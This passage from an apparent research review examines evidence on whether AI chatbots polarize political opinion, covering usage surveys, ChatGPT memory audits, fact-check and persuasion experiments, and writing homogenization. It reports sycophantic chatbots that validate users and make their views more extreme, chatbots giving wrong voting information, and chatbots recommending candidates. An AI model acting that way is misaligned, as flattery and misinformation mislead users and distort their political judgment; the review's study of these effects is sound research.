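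Reweighting also compares only the analogies on the list. If chatbots resemble neither network television nor social media, and the events in the example happen half the time, both analogies will average a Brier score of 0.58, worse than the 0.5 from always answering 50 percent. One could still score much better than the other by luck, and a forecaster who tracked only the odds between them would grow confident in an analogy that was doing worse than that baseline.

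## What studies of chatbots show so far

Each way of classifying chatbots implies something different about the people who use them, and researchers have begun to test some of these predictions.

1. If chatbots act like network television, their answers will vary little from user to user, and supporters of rival parties will come to hold more similar factual beliefs.
2. If they act like social media, their answers will adapt more and more to each user, and users' views will move apart.
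3. If control matters most, users' opinions will follow the slant of the chatbot's owner.

Some researchers assign people a conversation with a chatbot and measure their beliefs before and after. This can isolate the chatbot's effect, but it may be a conversation that few people would have started themselves. Others observe how people choose to use chatbots, which is more realistic but makes causes harder to identify.

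### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Few people get much of their news from chatbots so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people use one for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and that 1 percent call AI their main source. The figures come from the institute's Digital News Report, for which it surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. At this level of use, even a large effect on users would barely change national averages. If chatbots moved every weekly user by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the population average would move by half a point.

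Chatbot use is higher among people who are very left-wing (16 percent) or very right-wing (15 percent), partly because they are more interested in news. These people could reduce polarization most by moving towards the centre, but they could also increase it if chatbots reinforced their views.

Many people who use chatbots for news still read other sources. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 percent, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original articles, although people may overstate how often they click. The comparison with network television assumes that chatbots replace more varied sources, but for people who click through, the replacement is only partial.

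Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information depend heavily on the question asked. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, found that 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12 percent to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, about 56 percent said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so about 44 percent sometimes did. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites other surveys with figures from 8 to 40 percent.

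Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and classified 3.9 percent of them as political. In the political ones, users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they expressed opinions. These users had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them publicly, so they may not be typical. Still, an experiment that has people discuss tax policy with a chatbot for ten minutes probably tests an unusual kind of conversation.

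Zu also compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Americans' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, while messages from other countries didn't. People evidently express their political feelings to chatbots, but the study didn't measure whether the chatbots' replies changed those feelings.

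### Does the answer depend on who asks?

CITP tested this in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a fixed set of election questions from their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question doesn't change, so the repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two AI judges from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

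With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, which spans 6 points. A Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would therefore get answers less than 0.2 points apart on average. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone hardly changed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

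These preliminary results support the prediction that answers vary little by user, at least for ChatGPT when everyone asks the same question. People who write their own questions probably get more varied answers, because *Framing the Narrative* found that models' positions shift with the user's wording. The comparison with social media predicts that personalisation is growing, but testing that would require repeating the audit over several years.

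### Wrong answers about voting

Answers can differ more between chatbots than between users of the same one. An NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

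If Claude and ChatGPT answered the same 100 questions at these rates, Claude would get about 33 wrong and ChatGPT about 10. Even if Claude also got all 10 of those wrong, only ChatGPT would be right on the other 23, so the two would differ on nearly a quarter of the questions. That counts against the idea that all chatbots give much the same answers, although disagreeing about a registration deadline is different from disagreeing about politics.

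The number of voters affected is probably small. If the 12 percent of adults in AP-NORC's poll who used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote each asked one question, and 14 percent of the answers were wrong, about 1.7 percent of adults would have received a wrong answer. This could matter in a close race, but it is a problem of accuracy. It would increase polarization only if the errors mainly affected one party or led people to blame the other.

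McQue also reports that chatbots recommended candidates, which CITP rarely saw ChatGPT do. The two tests used different questions and mostly different chatbots, so both findings could be right.

### Can chatbots bring factual beliefs together?

In experiments, supporters of both parties often move towards the answer a chatbot gives them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six questions, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. In the control group, which saw no prior warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About 34 percent of this group went from at least moderate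 agreement to none, or to the economists' side.

People also accept corrections from a chatbot that leans the other way politically. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines before and after checking them with a chatbot. The researchers made one version lean left and another lean right by giving them partisan instructions and different lists of news sites to search. Accurate verdicts moved people's trust in the correct direction even when they came from the opposing side's chatbot.

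The chatbot's politics mattered only when it confirmed a true headline that clashed with a participant's politics. Confirmation then raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed to be on the other side than if it was moderate. More worryingly, participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't reach a verdict.

The older *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) had a less encouraging result. In its experiment, ChatGPT identified false headlines accurately but did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed dubious ones more when its answer was uncertain. The chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments could search the web and answer follow-up questions, which may be why they helped more, but the two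 studies also used different designs.

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who had a personalised LLM in their social network moved closer to the truth than a control group did. A chatbot can adapt its explanation to each user without changing the facts, so personalisation need not divide people in the way the comparison with social media assumes.

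The experiments as a whole support the prediction that chatbots can bring people's factual beliefs closer together, but they don't show that this is happening in the wider population. When both parties move towards the truth, the gap between them narrows only if the party that started further away moves more. That may not happen, because people's trust in a chatbot can depend on their party.

Trust in Grok already differs by party. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok. Naming Perplexity had no such effect.

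### Asking Grok on X

In the study Noah Smith cited, the same researchers analyzed 1.67 million fact-check requests and found that users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. This looks like an early version of the way cable news audiences split by party.

The similarity is limited because both services rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. A Republican who preferred Grok because of its owner's politics could therefore still see it reject claims from their own side, which would seldom happen to viewers of a partisan channel.

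Neither service was especially accurate. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. Versions of Grok available to developers came closer to the human rate than the version on X. These figures date from 2025 and may not describe current models.

Grok may also be replacing Community Notes, a system in which X's users write corrections and X displays those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper on this by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou. In the three months after X introduced Grok's replies, users requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than the earlier trend would have predicted. If Grok caused the drop, a system that a single company controls is replacing one that depends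 on agreement between people who usually disagree.

But most of the posts people ask Grok about would never have received a Community Note. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 such posts and found that only 7,745, or 11 percent, overlapped with Community Notes. For the rest, the alternative to Grok's answer was probably no correction.

### Do political opinions converge?

*DeliberationBench*, the largest experiment on ordinary discussion with chatbots, found that people's opinions changed but the political parties came no closer together. It recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned three-quarters of them to discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier events where citizens had discussed them with each other and questioned experts, so the researchers could compare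 the effects of talking to a chatbot with the effects of those events.

About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings of the proposals about American politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale, though some of that is the ordinary variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as it had at the citizens' events.

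| Change in opinions, in points | Citizens' events | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans, all proposals | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Spread of all participants' opinions (standard deviation), proposals about American politics | −0.13 | +0.11 |

The change of 0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. On the proposals about AI chatbots, the spread of opinions grew by a similar amount, 0.10. If the gap between the parties stayed the same while opinions spread out, people must have moved apart within their own parties. But the increase is uncertain because it didn't differ clearly from the change in the group that talked about travel. This result counts against the prediction of convergence, at least for opinions after one conversation, but it doesn't show that chatbots drove the parties apart.

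*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of divergence in millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The study scored each comment by how closely its words matched those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a user from the middle of their own side into its most extreme 30 percent.

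They attribute this to comments written with an LLM's help, which tended to echo the post they were answering. With that help, liberals wrote more liberal comments than usual when replying to liberal posts and more moderate ones when replying to conservative posts, though the first effect was stronger. The increase in polarization was also concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed more signs of LLM use.

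Wang and colleagues had to infer who was using an LLM from features such as a comment's length and predictability. They also measured posts, which may not reflect what people believed. LLMs write longer and more formal comments than most Reddit users, so an LLM-assisted comment could contain more of the phrases politicians use in Congress even if its author's opinion hadn't changed. The study supports the comparison with social media for what people write online, but is weak evidence about what they believe.

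### Agreement and extreme views

*DeliberationBench* and Wang and colleagues both suggest sycophancy as an explanation for their results, but neither varied how much the chatbot agreed with people. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose a political issue, write down their position and discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. They randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a supporter of the participant's party or the other party, and to either agree or disagree with the participant.

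People who talked to a chatbot that was on their side and agreed with them ended up with no more extreme views on the issue than people in the other groups. This is evidence against the idea that agreement alone quickly makes people more extreme.

The psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues reached a different result in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In their experiments, short conversations with chatbots that validated people's political views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Participants also preferred the flattering chatbots. The two studies' results may differ because of how strongly the chatbots flattered users. Kim's chatbots agreed with people's positions, while Rathje's were meant to validate them. It isn't yet clear whether the milder sycophancy of ordinary chatbots,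 repeated over months, makes people more extreme.

### Feelings towards the other party

Chatbots have reduced affective polarization in experiments, but mostly by playing roles they don't normally play. In Kim and colleagues' study, the most effective chatbot claimed to support the other party and agreed with the participant. It reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5, compared with a chatbot that also agreed but claimed to support the participant's own party. The gap shrank mainly because people felt warmer towards the other party.

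A chatbot that belonged to the participant's own party but disagreed with them also narrowed the gap, by 3.1 points, but mostly by making people feel less warmly towards their own side. Participants found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so a company that wanted them to come back would have little reason to offer such a chatbot.

When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the effects on their feelings had disappeared. The only remaining effect was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party thought their party was further from their own position on the issue.

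*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used a simpler design, in which 500 people spent ten minutes questioning a chatbot about environmental policy while it played a typical supporter of the other party. Afterwards they estimated that party's views more accurately and rated it 4.3 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. This warming was about twice what Piccardi and colleagues found after people spent a week with a less hostile feed on X. But the 4.3 degrees is the difference between the same people's ratings before the conversation and just after it, when they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find.

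Wang and colleagues found that Reddit comments became less toxic and hostile but more partisan after ChatGPT's release. Even comments that people seemed to have written themselves became less toxic and hostile. The researchers suggest that politer LLM-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, though something else could have made the forum more civil at that time. If they are right, a forecast based on the comparison with social media would get the direction of issue polarization right but the direction of affective polarization wrong.

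### Do users follow the owner's slant?

Chatbots can change people's political views when instructed to do so. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, showed this for policy questions. Lin and colleagues showed in *Nature* the same year that chatbots arguing for a candidate could shift voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot's owner who wanted to influence an election would therefore have an effective tool.

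In ordinary discussion, however, a chatbot's owner has made little difference so far. *DeliberationBench* tested six chatbots from companies as different as OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and found no significant overall difference in how they changed people's views. This is evidence against the third prediction for those models and topics. The proposals covered subjects such as energy, taxes and voting rules. The study left out immigration, where an owner's politics might matter more, because the facts had changed too much since the citizens' events.

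An obvious slant can also make a chatbot less persuasive. Before the conversation about economics, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning, which showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side, cut the chatbot's effect by 28 percent, from 1.20 points to 0.86. Participants who saw it wrote and argued more, which suggests that they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

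This offers only limited protection against a biased owner. People who had just read the warning still moved almost three-quarters as far as people who hadn't. Participants in He and colleagues' experiments followed partisan chatbots even though they had seen which news outlets each one used. Users would also find it hard to notice a slant like the one CITP found, which is mainly in what an answer emphasizes.

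Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If that makes Republicans less willing to accept its answers, ChatGPT could widen the gap between the parties without changing those answers.

### More uniform writing

The evidence that chatbots make people's writing more alike is stronger. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews research in which LLMs polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. An author's political affiliation, personality, gender and age were harder to predict from the polished text. College admission essays written entirely by LLMs also resembled each other closely, and asking a model to write as different people didn't solve the problem.

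Sourati and colleagues argue that the same narrowing affects perspectives and reasoning. Models learn the most common patterns in their training data, and later training to please human raters reduces variety further. When asked for opinions, models tend to reproduce the views of Western, liberal, well-educated people. The researchers worry that the popularity of step-by-step prompting will discourage more intuitive ways of solving problems.

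The research on polished writing seems to conflict with the Reddit study, in which authors' politics became more visible after ChatGPT's release. This may be because an LLM removes personal quirks when it edits someone's text, but picks up the politics of another person's post when it helps write a reply. If so, a chatbot's effect depends on the task.

Uniform writing fits the comparison with network television, but it is better evidence of less diverse expression than of agreement between parties, because two people can express opposite opinions in the same style.

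### Assigned conversations and ordinary use

In the studies that measured people's beliefs or feelings, researchers chose the conversation or the fact-check, while the studies that observed ordinary use didn't measure beliefs.

| Study | Chatbot | Who chose the conversation | Were beliefs or feelings measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zu | ChatGPT and others, 2023–2025 | users | no |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT, from late 2022 | users | no, only comments |
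| Renault and colleagues, requests on X | Grok and Perplexity, 2025 | users | no |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | GPT-4o | researchers | yes |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | researchers | yes |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | GPT-4.1 | researchers | yes |
| *DeliberationBench* | six models from 2025 | researchers | yes |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | researchers | yes |
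| CITP | participants' own ChatGPT, November 2026 | researchers | no, only answers |

The experiments also used models that are now at least a year old. The one study of a current chatbot, by CITP, measured its answers but not their effect on users. Newer models may not be much more persuasive, since DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret Hackenburg and colleagues' results as showing that reasoning before answering adds little persuasive power. But newer models could differ in accuracy or sycophancy, and either difference would change the forecast.

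Ordinary use could have a smaller effect than the experiments suggest, because most people ask chatbots practical questions and seldom discuss politics with them. It could also have a larger effect, because people who choose to use chatbots trust them more. The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news trust news from them, compared with 17 percent of people who don't use them for news. Experiments that recruit both users and non-users may underestimate the effect on daily users.
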